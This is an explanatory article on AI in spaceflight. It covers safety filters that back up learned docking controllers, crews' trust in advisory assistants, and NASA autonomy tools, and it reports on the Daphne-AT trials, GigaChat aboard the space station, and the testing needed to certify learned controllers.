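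Keeping a spacecraft safe doesn't guarantee that it will complete its task. In the 2026 docking study, a sufficiently poor network could still miss the dock with the filter running. The review recommends considering how often the monitor intervenes when comparing whole systems. If a network needs correcting every few seconds, its backup is in effect flying the spacecraft, and the conflict between the two controllers may waste propellant.

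People therefore keep two jobs that a monitor can't do well: noticing a danger that nobody modelled, if it develops slowly enough, and deciding what to do after the spacecraft has stopped. That decision is sometimes to overrule an automatic protection, as the Starliner team did to dock in 2024.

### Assistants whose mistakes pass through a person

An AI assistant that only gives advice can't operate equipment, so a wrong answer does no harm until an astronaut acts on it. That leaves time to catch the mistake. Herrmann separates this kind of case-by-case decision from continuous control. The simplest way to intervene in a single decision is to reject it, which requires no piloting skill.

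People reject an answer only if they doubt it. Herrmann writes that people who trust an assistant too little check everything, which takes time and makes the assistant pointless, while those who trust it too much accept its errors. In one AutoCAMS experiment, people followed 43 per cent of the assistant's mistakes. At that rate, if an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, about one answer in 230 leads to a wrong action.

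Herrmann suggests that people can learn how far to trust a system by testing it. For example, when software predicts that a pump is about to fail, an operator with a spare ready could leave the old pump running to see whether the warning was right. A crew could do the same with equipment that fails slowly and has a spare, but it could hardly do so with its only scrubber.

An assistant's explanation may make matters worse if it is wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that a system that only reports a malfunction is easier to deal with than one that gives misleading information. Their example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion. A fluent but wrong diagnosis is probably harder to disbelieve than a wrong gauge reading, because the assistant also gives reasons for it.

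NASA has tried several tools for crews that must manage with less help from the ground. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a seven-month test in which station astronauts managed a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, work that ground teams normally do. The software tracked 22 measurements from the analyser, could detect 70 faults and planned its upkeep. Astronauts used it 22 times, and together they and the software managed the analyser successfully 88 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't separate human errors from software errors. A failure rate of about one in eight may be tolerable for a water analyser, because the crew can try again later, but not for a cabin leak.

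Frank calls these tools AI, but the analyser's planner was custom code built around its operating constraints. Of the tools he describes aboard the station, the one with the most authority was a conventional script. After one action by an operator, it switched on and configured an experiment rack with 59 commands while checking 236 measurements, work that otherwise takes three flight controllers. In a ground simulation, software from the same programme ran an uncrewed habitat by itself, including its power and life support, with responses to 159 possible faults. Another tool traced alarms to their causes. NASA tested it on data from Orion's first test flight, using a model of about 3,500 possible failures. Flight controllers judged that it would help them understand faults faster. It could be particularly useful to a Mars crew facing 30 alarms from one failure, if it named the right cause.

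### The trials of Daphne

Daphne-AT, the assistant for life support faults, compares readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels with their normal ranges, suggests causes and shows the crew a procedure. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it combines logic with data-driven methods, so it is only partly a learned system.

*Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, held in a virtual-reality copy of NASA's practice habitat. Twelve graduate students handled five faults using Daphne and five without it. With Daphne, they resolved more faults in less time and found the work less demanding, but their awareness of the spacecraft's condition did not change significantly.

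In the second, more realistic trial, eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days in the actual habitat. Daphne made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who led the research, thinks the crews' training and experience partly explain why their results differed from the students'. The crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to solve different faults. Because the supply of faults was limited, they may no longer have needed much help with them. With only eight crews, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

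Astronauts resemble the second group more than the first, so the habitat result better indicates how much time Daphne would save them on familiar faults. An assistant may help more with a fault that nobody has practised, which is when a crew far from Earth would need it most but be least able to recognise wrong advice. A trial that deliberately included wrong advice on unfamiliar faults would be more informative than another comparison of average times.

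### What AI does aboard in late 2026

The clearest current example on the space station is GigaChat, a language model from the Russian bank Sber that arrived on 27 November 2025. It prepares and processes the crew's reports, according to Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026). Roscosmos said a year later that it wanted to bring the model into full operation as an assistant that works without a link to Earth, a plan also reported in Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» сообщил о планах расширить задачи GigaChat на МКС* (2026).

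Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, who docked the Progress by hand in March 2026, was one of the first two cosmonauts to try GigaChat. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), he said after landing in July that AI on the station was still being tested and was not yet a real assistant to the crew. Its developers would have to adapt it to the station's noise, its technical terms and the crew's mixture of Russian and English. Someone can correct misheard speech in a report later, but in an emergency, repeating a question could use up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

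NASA and the software company Red Hat are working on an offline assistant that helps a crew diagnose and treat illness. Tarre (2026), in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Red Hat's open-source AI may become an all-important tool for astronauts*, both describe it as being in testing. The known systems differ widely in what they may do:

| System | Authority | Status |
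|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Prepares and processes reports | Aboard the station since November 2025 |
| NASA's medical assistant | Supports diagnosis and treatment by the crew | In testing in mid-2026 |
| Daphne-AT | Suggests causes and procedures | Tested in a laboratory and a habitat on Earth |
| Stanford's network | Proposed paths to a conventional solver | One session on Astrobee, February 2025 |
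| Naval Research Laboratory's network | Controlled the robot's movement | About seven minutes on Astrobee, May 2025 |

None of these systems controls the station's own thrusters or life support. The only one that directly commanded movement controlled a small robot, with a conventional controller ready to replace it. GigaChat would most likely cause harm indirectly, for example by putting a wrong measurement in a report. Engineers on the ground might then plan around that number, but they would usually have hours or days to notice the error.

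Tremper argued in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (July 2026) that AI was not yet intelligent enough to keep travellers safe through the unknowns of a flight. For flight controls, a more capable model would solve only part of the problem, because a programme also needs evidence of how often the model fails. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a learned docking controller fails less than once in 1,000 approaches would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure. Simulators can run that many, but they cover only the conditions people thought to include.
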